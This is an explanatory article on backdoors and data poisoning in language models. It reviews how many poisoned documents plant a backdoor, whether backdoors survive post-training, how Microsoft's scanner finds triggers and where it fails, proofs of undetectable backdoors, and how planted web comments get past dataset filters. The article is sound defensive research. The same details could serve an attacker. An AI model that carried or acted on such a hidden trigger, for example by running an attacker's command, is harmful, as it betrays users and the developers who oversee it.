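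Near the threshold, the attack's success depended heavily on chance. Four runs with the same data counts, differing only in their random seeds, ended with attack success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7%. Their final training losses were almost identical, so a developer could not have told them apart by watching the loss.

A threshold of 750 to 1,000 is far above 50, and other studies have produced different figures. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) trained a 7-billion-weight model to give a fixed reply to a fixed trigger and found that success jumped between 640 and 832 examples. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) used adapters, which are small add-on sets of weights, and found that a reliable backdoor took about 23 examples in a 1.5-billion-weight model and 15 or fewer in a 7-billion-weight one.

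The number of poisoned documents needed can stay nearly constant as the clean data grows, but still vary from about 15 to about 1,000 between experiments. The studies differ in their models, learning rates, behaviours and definitions of success, and nobody has a formula that predicts the threshold for a new combination. No particular count of suspicious examples is therefore low enough for a developer to ignore.

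### When the share still matters

In experiments by Pallakonda and colleagues, the share of poisoned data affected whether the backdoor stayed hidden. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 backdoored models misbehaved on at most 2% of requests without the trigger. When poisoned examples were in the majority, only 7 of 27 stayed within that limit. The clean examples seem to teach the model when not to misbehave, so an attacker needs them to keep the backdoor hidden.

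Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found a more extreme case, in which the backdoor appeared only after clean data was added. They told a model to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers requested by a user with a particular name. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. When the team added to the training data 100,000 number lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the copy answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt contained that name, and never for other prompts.

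Clarke and colleagues suggest that contrast explains this. If every example has both the number task and the name, nothing in the data shows which of them goes with the hidden trait. Adding examples of the same task without the name or the trait shows that the trait goes with the name. Extra training does not explain the result, because training for just as long on the poisoned lists alone had no effect. With the dataset fixed at 30,000 examples, the effect peaked when 30% of them were poisoned and vanished when all of them were.

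This is the opposite of what the older argument predicts, but the effect was strongest when the clean examples closely resembled the poisoned ones, and unrelated data weakened it. A minimum number of poisoned examples was still necessary. All the experiments used fine-tuning or small image classifiers, so it isn't clear whether the varied text of a web corpus would provide the same contrast. Still, the results are a problem for anyone who tests a suspicious dataset by training on it alone, because the test might show nothing even though the same data might produce a backdoor once it is mixed with clean examples.

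The older argument holds up best for attacks that aim to make a model worse in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, pretrained pairs of models, one poisoned and one clean, and compared their perplexity on ordinary text. If Δ is the relative increase caused by poisoning and ε is the poisoned share, their results roughly follow a power law:

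Δ ≈ C × ε^a

C and a are constants for a given model at a given point in training, but both drift as training continues. Because the damage depends on ε, a fixed amount of poison does less harm as the corpus grows. The same would apply to protests like Poison Fountain, which aim to cause this kind of general damage.

### How far the 250-document result extends

Some coverage made the study sound broader than it was. Fortune (2025) reported that the same small number of bad files had affected "the largest models on the market". The largest model in the study had 13 billion weights, less than half as many as the larger Olmo 3 model. The UK AISI's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* said more cautiously that attacks "may be easier than previously believed". Anthropic also stressed that the backdoors were simple and low-stakes, and that it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for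 larger models or more harmful behaviour.

The study also used less training data relative to model size, at most 40 tokens per weight, while the larger Olmo 3 trained on about 170. In Olmo 3's data, 250 such documents would make up about one token in 13 million, roughly a twentieth of the smallest share in the study. The trend gives some reason to expect that the attack would still work, but nobody has shown that it does. Souly and colleagues also argue that poisoning gets easier with scale, because a larger corpus gives attackers more places to plant the same number of documents. This is plausible, but it is an inference about how developers collect data, which their experiments did not examine.

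It is more doubtful that 250 documents would be enough for complex behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that producing gibberish is very different from stealing data, and that the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data. Souly and colleagues also left open whether harder behaviours need more data.

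Hu and colleagues have since tested a harder behaviour, in which the trigger makes an agent run an attacker's command. With 250 poisoned documents in the pretraining data, the attack never worked in models of 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion weights, even with 32 tries per prompt. With 2,500 documents, it worked on at most 1.4% of prompts. With 50,000, it worked on 0.6% of prompts in the smallest model, 20.8% in the middle one and 0.8% in the largest.

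The last results are hard to interpret because they differ by a factor of more than 30 even though the count was the same each time. Each comes from a single training run, so chance could account for much of the difference. When Hu and colleagues repeated another experiment on the 4-billion-parameter model with three seeds, the success rates ranged from 3.8% to 20%.

The experiments also differed in more than the attack's goal, so they don't show that running a command takes 200 times as many documents as producing gibberish. The documents in these low-dose experiments averaged about 200 tokens, so 250 of them contained about an eighth as much text as Souly and colleagues used. Hu and colleagues also measured success after post-training, which can weaken a backdoor, whereas the gibberish experiments measured it during and directly after pretraining. Any of these differences might explain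 the failures. The results do show that 250 documents are not always enough to poison a language model.

All of these pretraining experiments put the poisoned documents straight into the training data, but a real attacker would have to get them there. Anthropic considers this the main obstacle. It argues that the exact number of documents has never been what limits attackers, since anyone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that an attacker would have to poison between 100,000 and 1 million web pages to get 250 documents into a finished corpus.

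## Whether a backdoor can be removed or found after training

If enough poisoned documents reach the corpus for the model to learn a backdoor, post-training might still overwrite it, even if nobody suspects it exists. Otherwise, somebody might find it by examining the finished model. Relying on post-training looks easier, since every assistant goes through it anyway, but a developer who doesn't know the trigger has no simple way to check that the backdoor is gone.

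### What researchers found in 2024

The best-known early test is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic put backdoors in a Claude model. One backdoor made the model repeat a hostile sentence, and another made it write insecure code. They then tried to remove the backdoors with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on examples of good answers; reinforcement learning, which rewards the better of the model's own answers; and adversarial training, which looks for prompts that make the model misbehave and trains it to behave well on them.

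According to a summary in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), none of the three methods removed the backdoors, and adversarial training made them harder to detect. Souly and colleagues note that the backdoors were most persistent in larger models and in those that reasoned in hidden text before answering. They add that supervised fine-tuning was the most effective of the methods, especially on small models.

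Zhang and colleagues pointed out as a limitation that Hubinger's team had added the backdoors after pretraining, by fine-tuning on a large amount of malicious data, which normally requires inside access. A backdoor added during pretraining has to survive more subsequent training, so Zhang's team poisoned the pretraining data of models with 600 million to 7 billion weights, then trained them into chatbots on clean data.

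Three of the four attacks persisted: the backdoor that made models output gibberish, the one that made them repeat their prompts, and the planted preferences. The gibberish backdoor persisted even when the poisoned share fell from 0.1% to 0.001%. The backdoor meant to make models comply with harmful requests did not persist, although the trigger still disturbed the largest model's answers. Here, "persisted" means only that poisoned models still differed measurably from clean ones after post-training.

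This exception may have arisen because the post-training data included safe answers to harmful requests, which train the model directly against that backdoor. Ordinary post-training data has no examples that train it so directly against the gibberish backdoor.

### Continuing to train on clean data

Souly's team tested the simplest remedy, which is to keep training without the poison. They used the 6.9-billion-weight version of Pythia and a backdoor that switched its output to German. Once the backdoor worked almost every time, they continued pretraining on clean data for at least 1,700 batches, or about 3.6 billion tokens. The attack success rate fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had arranged the poisoned examples. One backdoor's success rate fell faster than another's at first but was later the higher of the two. With only three arrangements to compare, the team did not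 try to derive a rule.

In a separate run, the researchers poisoned five batches near the end of Pythia's original training schedule and completed the schedule with clean data. The backdoor's success rate fell roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of clean batches. On such a curve, the 100 batches after the tenth weaken the backdoor about as much as the next 1,000, and each further drop of that size takes about ten times as much training as the one before. Near-trigger accuracy, which the poisoning had lowered, recovered quickly, so the weakened backdoor was also harder to discover by accident.

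Fine-tuning removed backdoors more thoroughly. When the team put all the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning for Llama 3.1 8B, about 100,000 subsequent clean examples cut the backdoor's success rate to nearly zero. As a stand-in for safety training, they also trained models on German questions with English answers. About 100 of these examples cut the success rate of the language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 nearly eliminated the backdoor in Pythia.

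These figures are encouraging, but the stand-in had a big advantage. The hidden behaviour was answering in German, and the new examples taught the model to answer in English even when the user wrote in German. A developer who doesn't know what a backdoor does can oppose it this directly only if safety training already covers the behaviour, as it does for helping with harmful requests. Souly's team acknowledge that they did not test realistic post-training, and they suspect that the GPT-3.5 Turbo backdoor was unusually easy to remove because OpenAI's fine-tuning service probably changes only a small number of weights.

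### A backdoor that lasted through all of post-training

Hu and colleagues ran a more realistic test in October 2026. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, using the design of Qwen3, a family of open models. Each size trained on the same 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. The poisoned tokens amounted to about half a million documents of 200 tokens each, far more than the 250 documents that were enough to make a model produce gibberish.

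Everything after pretraining was clean. The team followed the same sequence as Olmo 3 to turn each model into a command-line agent, which carries out requests by issuing text commands to a computer. The models first trained on about 144,000 examples of good answers, then on 9,369 pairs of better and worse answers, and finally on 200 exercises that a program marked. The backdoor was supposed to make the finished agent run an attacker's command. These are the average success rates for the 4-billion-weight model over three training runs:

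| Measure | After good examples | After paired answers | After marked exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one success in 32 attempts | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Single attempts that succeeded | 48.7% | 48.3% | 50.9% |

Both rows describe the same responses, 32 for each prompt. The backdoor failed in all 32 attempts on about 7% of prompts. Almost no prompts would have had that result if every attempt had an independent 50.9% chance of success, so the backdoor worked very reliably on some requests and poorly or not at all on others. The first row is the relevant measure for an attacker who gets many tries, but the risk to one person whose agent meets the trigger once is about half, as the second row shows.

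After the last stage, single-attempt rates across the three runs ranged from 37.2% to 61.8%. With a second kind of trigger, the 4-billion-weight model ran the command at least once on only 10.5% of prompts and in 1.8% of single attempts. The figure of roughly 92% is the result for the more successful of the two triggers on the largest of the three models.

The first stage of clean post-training raised the backdoor's single-attempt success rate from 3.8% to 48.7%. Hu's team explain that the pretrained model had not yet learned the conversation format the agent uses, so it could hardly show the behaviour. A developer who tested the model right after pretraining would have badly underestimated the danger, even if they knew the trigger.

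The developer's ordinary tests would not have revealed the backdoor. The poisoned agents produced the attacker's command in 0.0% of responses to a standard set of 300 command-line requests, and in at most 0.06% of responses to the test prompts with the trigger removed. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for clean ones. After post-training, 67.2% of the poisoned agents' commands began correctly, compared with 64.6% for the clean agent, and 11.5% matched the reference answer exactly, compared with 11.9%.

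The attack also succeeded more often in larger models. After the last training stage, single attempts succeeded 0.7% of the time in the smallest model, 10.9% in the middle one and 50.9% in the largest. Hu's team expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable, but they are extrapolating from three sizes, and even the largest is tiny by commercial standards. The models also had no midtraining stage like Olmo 3's, which might weaken a backdoor. The attacker's command was a fixed piece of text, and the team leave open whether a behaviour that has to adapt to its circumstances would be as persistent.

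### A planted preference that mostly faded

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, published three months earlier, found almost the opposite trend. It estimates how many planted comments survive filtering and also reports an experiment on five models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights. The poisoned text favoured one company over a rival and contained no trigger. The researchers measured the effect by comparing the probabilities that a model gave to a sentence and to the same sentence with the companies' names swapped.

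Pretraining on data with 0.1% poison shifted the smallest model's preferences by 18.6 percentage points compared with a clean model. After fine-tuning on clean conversations, 7.4 points remained, about 40% of the effect. The shift fell from 20.7 points to 0.9 in the 709-million-weight model and from 19.0 to 2.6 in the 1.3-billion-weight model, so both kept less than 15% of the effect. At two lower doses, the 1.3-billion-weight model kept roughly a fifth of the effect and the smallest kept about three fifths. The exact percentages are uncertain because the remaining differences are small and rest on 20 test questions for each of three pairs of companies. However, the larger models lost more of the effect at every dose.

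The experiments differ in several ways that could matter:

| | Hu and colleagues | *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 0.6 to 4 billion weights | 65 million to 1.3 billion weights |
| Planted behaviour | An action after a trigger | A preference with no trigger |
| Pretraining tokens | 100 billion for every size | 2.6 billion for the smallest model, 52 billion for the largest |
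| Poisoned tokens at 0.1% | 100 million for every size | 2.6 million for the smallest model, 52 million for the largest |
| Clean post-training | Three stages | One stage |
| Main measure | Success rate after post-training | Shift in preference before and after fine-tuning |

The amount of poison does not obviously explain why the preference faded in larger models. In that experiment, the amount of poison increased with model size, and the largest model received about 20 times as much as the smallest, which if anything should have helped it keep the preference. The number of post-training stages does not explain it either, since the agents went through more clean training and kept their backdoor.

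The kind of behaviour may be more important. A preference with no trigger affects the model's answers to ordinary questions, and fine-tuning on conversations changes those answers. A hidden action depends on a trigger that the clean data does not contain, so post-training is less likely to disturb it. This can't be the whole explanation, because the preferences that Zhang and colleagues planted also had no trigger, yet they still had a measurable effect after post-training in models of up to 7 billion weights.

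The two trends also concern different quantities. The preference experiment measured how much of an effect each model lost. Hu's team could not measure that because their pretrained models could barely show the backdoor. Their larger models may have been better at keeping what they learned, or they may have learned it more thoroughly.

The studies do not contradict each other. A developer cannot infer from the fading preference that hidden actions will also fade, or from the lasting backdoor that propaganda in a corpus will slant the finished assistant. Measuring how much depends on the trigger would require planting both behaviours in models of the same sizes, with the same amounts of poison, and giving them all the same post-training.

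### Microsoft's scanner

Post-training may not remove a backdoor, so the alternative is to look for it. Testing with ordinary prompts is unlikely to reveal a rare trigger. Trying every possible string is impractical because a modern language model's vocabulary often exceeds 32,000 tokens, which allows more than 10²² five-token triggers. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that uses three signs to narrow the search.

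The first sign is that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples. When the team gave a model only the formatting marks that normally come just before a user's message, its output often included nearly complete poisoned examples, with the trigger. In tests on 12 backdoored copies of one small model, the output resembled poisoned training examples more closely than clean ones.

The second sign is a change in the model's internal calculations when the trigger is present. Language models use a mechanism called attention, which sets how strongly each token influences the processing of later ones. In backdoored models, the tokens of a trigger influenced one another strongly but had little connection with the rest of the prompt. The output also became more predictable. Researchers measure this with entropy:

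H = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the probability of each possible next token. The entropy is about 6.9 if 1,000 tokens are equally likely, and zero if one token is certain. A trigger that always produces the same sentence pushes the entropy close to zero, whereas an ordinary request for a poem leaves many possible continuations.

The third sign is that triggers are "fuzzy", meaning that part of a trigger, or a slightly altered version, often works too. In the smallest models the team tested, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time, while another family was much less sensitive. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the original trigger could activate backdoors. Fuzzy triggers make the scanner's task easier because it doesn't have to recover the exact trigger.

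The scanner uses the signs in sequence. It samples 510 outputs from the model with different settings and looks for recurring fragments, using a technique that biologists apply to DNA. It then puts each fragment x in front of a few simple prompts and calculates a score:

score(x) = average over prompts of (γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × divergence)

The attention term measures how strongly the fragment influences the rest of the prompt, and the entropy term measures how unpredictable the output is. The divergence term measures how likely the model's normal answer remains when the fragment is present. The constants γ, δ and ζ weight the three terms. A real trigger should make all three terms low, so the scanner keeps the ten fragments with the lowest scores. It then compares the model's answers with and without each fragment, and reports a backdoor if any fragment changes the answers enough.

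### How well the scanner works

The team tested 47 backdoored models and 13 clean ones, ranging in size from 270 million to 14 billion weights. They had poisoned 45 of the backdoored models themselves and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face.

In 41 of the backdoored models, the trigger produced a fixed sentence. The scanner caught 36 of these, or 88%, and raised no false alarms on the clean models. In the other six, the trigger made the model write insecure code, and the scanner caught five. It caught one of them using a string that did not resemble the real trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code. The scanner missed a model when the trigger was not among the recurring fragments or did not make the final ten.

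Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. Even if the true rate were 20%, the scanner would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. The false-alarm rate matters because Microsoft aims to scan models on a large scale. Hugging Face hosts more than two million models, and a scan of the whole site with a 1% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about 20,000 of them.

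Microsoft says that the scanner needs the model's files, so it cannot examine a model that users reach only through a company's website or programming interface. It also works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response, because it can detect one by checking whether the answers to different questions have become alike. The search for the trigger requires no knowledge of the hidden behaviour, but the final verdict may. To recognise insecure code, for example, the team had to know that code was worth checking and add a program that finds security flaws.

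Another limitation is that all of the team's own models acquired their backdoors through fine-tuning, in which poisoned examples can make up a large part of a small dataset. A model might retain a much weaker memory of a few hundred poisoned documents among billions in a pretraining corpus, especially after post-training. The paper does not test this, so its detection rate is weak evidence of how well the method would find backdoors like the one in Hu's agents.

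The scanner also assumes that the trigger is a fixed phrase, as *ToxScreen* (2026) points out. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried the memorisation step on a model whose backdoor responded to the meaning of a prompt. Only one of 512 sampled outputs was related to the backdoor, and that one would not have activated it. The experiment tested the idea behind the scanner's first step, using simpler sampling than Microsoft does, so it does not give a detection rate for the full scanner. It suggests, however, that a clean result means much less if the trigger might be a subject or a tone.

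A positive result is more useful because the developer can then stop using the model or try to remove the behaviour that was found. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied how such a behaviour might be removed from models of 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched language after a trigger. It used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that break a model's internal activity into separate features. Some features identified the trigger almost perfectly but did not necessarily control what the model did next. Suppressing certain other features did stop the switch. A repair that disables only the part of the model that recognises the trigger may therefore fail, so the developer would need to test the repaired model with the trigger.

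### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some attackers can plant backdoors that even a better scanner could not find, provided that certain standard assumptions of cryptography hold.

A customer, such as a bank, might pay another company to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories such as "approve" and "refuse". A dishonest company could return a classifier with a backdoor and keep a secret key. With the key, it could reverse the decision on any loan application by changing the application slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell the classifier from an honestly trained one. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the classifier's size.

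There are two main theorems, and they protect the attacker against different kinds of test:

1. If one-way functions exist, then for every training procedure there is a backdoor that no efficient test can detect by submitting inputs and looking at the answers. A one-way function is easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on such functions.
2. If certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard in the worst case, then one particular type of network can contain a backdoor that no efficient test can detect even with full access to the weights.

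The first proof uses digital signatures. The backdoored classifier checks whether part of the input is a valid signature for the rest, which only someone with the secret key can produce. A tester without the key has no practical way to find an input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original by submitting inputs. Seeing inputs that activated the backdoor does not help anyone create new ones. However, the theorem does not guarantee that the signature check is hidden from someone who reads the weights, and such a person might well notice it.

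The second theorem does cover inspection of the weights, but it applies to a much simpler network:

output = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

Here x is the input, and each gᵢ is a list of weights that the training procedure picks at random and then leaves fixed, adjusting only the wᵢ. The dishonest company follows the procedure on exactly the data the customer specified, except that it replaces the random gᵢ with numbers that only look random. These numbers contain a hidden pattern, and anyone who knows it can alter an input so that every cosine changes sign, which reverses the decision. Detecting the pattern would mean solving one of the lattice problems. A second construction does the same for another type of network with one hidden layer, under a different hardness assumption. With both constructions, unlike the signature method, anyone who sees a single altered input next to the original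 can work out the key.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that any network can be converted into a slightly larger one that gives identical answers but that gradient descent, the standard training method, cannot change. In principle, a dishonest trainer can therefore make a backdoor immune to further training. However, a customer who tried to fine-tune such a network would notice that it did not learn anything.

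### What the proof means for language models

The first theorem has the clearer lesson for language models. It deals with classifiers, but a language model is also large enough to contain a signature check, and the paper shows that small networks can perform some of these checks. If the company that trained a model is dishonest, passing any number of tests on its answers does not prove that the model has no backdoor, and users who reach the model only through a website can test only its answers.

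The second theorem applies less readily to language models, because training adjusts weights throughout them, while the networks in the proof keep their first layer at its initial values. Goldwasser's team call their construction a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive repeated training. So the theorem does not establish that anyone can hide a backdoor in a modern language model from someone who has all the weights.

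The proofs by Goldwasser's team assume that the attacker trains the network and can therefore build it by hand or choose its random numbers. Someone who plants documents can do neither, so the proofs don't show that poisoned web pages can create an undetectable backdoor. The team thought that data poisoning would probably not meet their standard for undetectability, because earlier researchers had found statistical traces of it in trained networks.

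A recent proof supports part of this view. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers whose only influence on the model comes from how they label the training examples. The central argument is short:

1. To plant the backdoor, the attacker supplies examples with and without the trigger, and training produces a model that can tell them apart.
2. The training procedure is therefore a method for learning what counts as a trigger.
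3. A defender who has as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and learn the same rule.

It follows that a trigger too complicated for the defender to learn from examples is also too complicated for the attacker to teach. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the rule for the trigger was simple, the attack worked and the defender could reconstruct the rule. When the rule was as hard to learn as a cryptographic problem, neither the attack nor the reconstruction did better than chance.

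The third step is the weak point for a defender. Before an attack, the defender usually has no examples of the trigger, and Kaneko's proof doesn't provide a way to get any. The proof also concerns working out a backdoor's rule, not discovering that a backdoor exists. The result is more useful after an incident, when investigators have inputs that made the model misbehave and want to block similar ones. It doesn't apply to someone who edits the weights directly.

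All of this is consistent with Microsoft's results. The theorems show that a sufficiently capable trainer can create some backdoors that escape a whole class of tests, but a scanner can still catch many of the cruder ones. A clean scan is therefore only evidence that the model lacks the kinds of backdoor the scanner can detect.

### Preventing harm without finding the backdoor

Since removal and detection can both fail, some researchers recommend protections that work even if the backdoor remains. Goldwasser and colleagues analysed one that adds random noise to each input and averages the classifier's answers. This cancels the effect of small, carefully chosen changes to the input, but the defender has to know roughly how large those changes will be, and too much noise makes the classifier useless. It is also hard to see how to apply this to a text prompt, where the smallest possible change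 is a different character.

For agents, Hu and colleagues favour checking actions before they take effect. Whatever the trigger is, the attacker's command must reach the user's computer, where other software can block it or ask the user to approve it. The developer can also run the agent in an isolated environment with access to only the files it needs. These measures don't require anyone to know the trigger, or even that there is one. However, they can fail if the harmful action looks routine, and they do nothing about a model that gives slanted advice.

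## What curating a dataset can and cannot remove

Keeping poisoned documents out of the training run avoids the need to find and remove a backdoor later. Developers do not design their filters to find planted documents, but the filters will remove some of them along with other unwanted text. How many they remove depends on what each filtering step measures.

### What each step measures

A crawler saves a web page as HTML, the code that tells a browser what to display. In the first step, text extraction, a program keeps the main text and discards menus, footers and advertisements. *CuraWeb* (2026), which turns twelve years of Common Crawl into a training dataset, uses Resiliparse for this step. Such programs work from the page's layout and can usually separate an article from a menu, but they do not separate what the site's owner wrote from what visitors added underneath.

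Extraction also loses information that a curator looking for poisoned data might want. *CORTEX* (2026) compares its own pipeline with those behind four well-known web datasets (FineWeb, DCLM, C4 and Nemotron-CC) and reports that none of those four pipelines extracts metadata such as a publication date. To check whether the same odd claim had appeared on a thousand pages in one week, a curator would have to go back to the original crawl.

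In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested some rule-based filters separately on a sample of Common Crawl. One rule removes a document if too many of its lines, paragraphs or short runs of words are repeats, and it left 45.3% of the text. Another requires at least two occurrences of words from a list of eight very common English words, such as "the" and "with", and it left 50.4%.

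The nearest thing to a security check is a blocklist of web addresses. The pipeline in *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) blocks known malicious domains and also uses a model to find text that the developer's policies prohibit. Both measures catch only problems that somebody has already recognised. A site with no record of malicious activity passes the blocklist, and an unfair comparison of two car makers probably doesn't break any content policy.

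The language filter is a small classifier that estimates how likely a document is to be in the developer's chosen language. *CuraWeb* keeps documents that score above 0.5 for English. In tests by Mohri and colleagues, an English filter kept 28.2% of the text, removing more than either of the two rules.

A quality classifier is usually another small model, trained to recognise text that resembles a chosen standard, such as Wikipedia or educational material. Some developers combine several measurements instead. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a score for Indian-language documents that combines length, script, invalid characters, repetition, boilerplate, web links, safety signals and perplexity.

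Quality scores can catch crude poison. *Winter Soldier* (2025) ran an off-the-shelf quality classifier on its own poisoned documents, and the classifier rated all of them low quality. The study made no attempt to disguise them, however, so the result is weak evidence that quality scores would catch poison in fluent prose.

Deduplication removes copies. *CuraWeb* computes a hash of every document and keeps one document per hash, which reduced 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion. Near-copies have different hashes, so *JoyAI-LLM Flash* breaks each document into short overlapping sequences and looks for documents that have many of them in common. If A and B are the sets of sequences from two documents, the usual measure is:

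similarity = (number of sequences in both A and B) / (number in A or B or both)

Two 1,000-word articles that differ in a single word near the middle share 987 of the 1,001 seven-word sequences found in either one. That is a similarity of 98.6%, so the developer would keep only one of them.

Some developers add a last step, synthetic rewriting, in which a language model rephrases web pages in cleaner prose. The rewriting is meant to keep the meaning of each page, so it may preserve false claims while making them better written.

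A poisoned document differs from an ordinary one in what its author wants a model to learn, and none of these measurements captures that intent. The filters are meant to improve performance, but Mohri and colleagues question whether they do so when a developer has enough computing power. They trained models of up to a billion weights on a small sample of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it. For models with at least 330 million weights, the unfiltered sample eventually gave better predictions than any filtered version. Adding documents with their words in random order did no lasting harm and often helped.

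A developer who took this advice would loosen the filters and lose any protection they happened to give. Mohri and colleagues mention that someone could construct harmful data, such as false content that looks exactly like high-quality text, but they did not find large amounts of it in Common Crawl. That is reassuring for average performance, but a backdoor may need only a few hundred documents.

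### Following planted comments through the filters

Victoria Graf and colleagues developed a method called HalfLife to estimate how much planted text would survive all this. They describe it in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, where they apply it to comments that visitors leave on web pages. The estimate is a product of three probabilities:

P(comment reaches the corpus) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

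The team scanned 181,857 pages from a Common Crawl collection of late 2025 and found comments on 3.4% of them. To avoid harming real websites, they worked with stored copies and replaced the existing comments with short texts of their own. They then ran the pages through Resiliparse and the filters Ai2 had published for Olmo 3.

| Step | Share that passes | Share of all crawled pages remaining |
|---|---|---|
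| Page has comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| Page passes the rule-based filters | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| Page passes the English filter | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 0.13% |

The three filters together kept 5.5% of the pages (0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471). The whole chain kept 0.13%, or about one crawled page in 750.

This figure is the share of crawled pages that would carry a planted comment into the corpus if somebody had placed one on every page with comments. It is not an estimate of how much poison real corpora contain. Many sites would prevent somebody from planting a comment. In a separate count, Graf and colleagues found that fewer than a quarter of the pages with comments let people post without an account, and some sites have defences that do not show in the page's code. The result also comes from a single pipeline,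 and other developers may filter more or less strictly.

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is more than Wikipedia's share of Olmo 3's documents, which is 0.067%. However, the 0.13% is a share of the crawl, while Wikipedia's figure is a share of the much smaller corpus. Measuring both against the corpus would widen the gap, because the surviving comments would make up a larger share of the corpus than of the crawl.

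The filters removed 94.5% of the pages with planted comments, but they also removed 92.8% of the pages where the team left the original comments in place. Graf and colleagues do not consider this difference significant, so the high removal rate is weak evidence of protection against poisoning. Most planted comments disappeared because the pages around them were too short, too repetitive, not in English or badly written.

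Deduplication made no difference. The test's filter compares whole documents, and a comment is a small part of a page. Two unrelated 1,000-word pages with the same 40-word comment have a similarity of only about 1.7% by the measure above. The test did not include another step in Olmo 3's pipeline, which cuts long passages that recur across pages and might catch some repeated comments.

Advertisements also let outsiders put text on other people's pages, but Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages. About 93% of the slots were empty, because a page normally fetches its advertisements only when a browser runs the page's code, and Common Crawl saves pages without running it. When the team loaded 10,000 pages with a crawler that does run the code, most advertisements appeared, but inside separate frames whose text the crawler could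 not read. A small share of slots contained readable text, but none of it came from advertisers. Nobody designed this isolation to protect training data, and a change in how websites display advertising could end it.

Rewriting was much more selective than the other steps in which poisons it removed. The team planted four kinds of poison, then had a language model rephrase the documents paragraph by paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. Random characters, which teach a model to produce gibberish, survived in 1.2% of documents, and word-for-word repetition, which teaches a model to reveal its instructions, survived in 1.0%. In documents that paired a trigger with an unsafe answer, the answer survived 70.0% of the time but the trigger only 6.7%, so in most cases the model would have had no trigger to connect the answer to. Claims that one company was better than its rival survived in 65.3% of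 documents.

Rewriting works well against unnatural strings and poorly against slanted opinion. Clean fine-tuning had roughly the opposite strength. In the experiments on planted preferences, it removed most of the slant from larger models. The two might work well together, but Graf and colleagues tested them separately. Rewriting protects a developer only if the rewritten page replaces the original, because if both go into the corpus, the model still trains on the poison.

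Graf and colleagues suggest ways to address comments more directly. Extraction software could remove comments or filter them separately from the article. A developer could give less weight to pages where anyone can post, or compare successive crawls of a page and treat newly added comments as riskier. Removing all comments would be simplest, but it would discard a lot of useful discussion. These proposals all use information about where a passage came from, which the present filters mostly ignore.

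### When the developer knows what to remove

Filtering works much better when the developer can describe the unwanted text in advance. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to stop models from learning biology that might help someone build a weapon. They had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject. Any document in the training corpus with at least two of these terms went to a second filter, a classifier trained on nearly 200,000 labelled examples to tell hazardous biology from harmless text.

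Searching for words takes little computing, and it cleared about 92% of the pretraining documents. Running the classifier on the remaining 8% took less than 1% of the computing used to train a model. In the strictest version, the team skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list had flagged.

"Deep Ignorance" compares several models with 6.9 billion weights, trained from scratch, some of them on data filtered to remove hazardous knowledge. On one of the two main tests of that knowledge, the filtered models did no better than chance, with no measurable loss of general ability. They also resisted relearning this knowledge during 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text on the subject, over ten times as much training as models with safeguards added after pretraining could withstand.

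Filtering has two main limits. The filtered models lacked the removed facts, but they could still read and use a relevant passage if a user put it in the prompt. Filtering also seems to work less well for general tendencies. Other teams that removed toxic text from pretraining data found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small number of documents, but not for tendencies that a model can pick up almost anywhere in the data.

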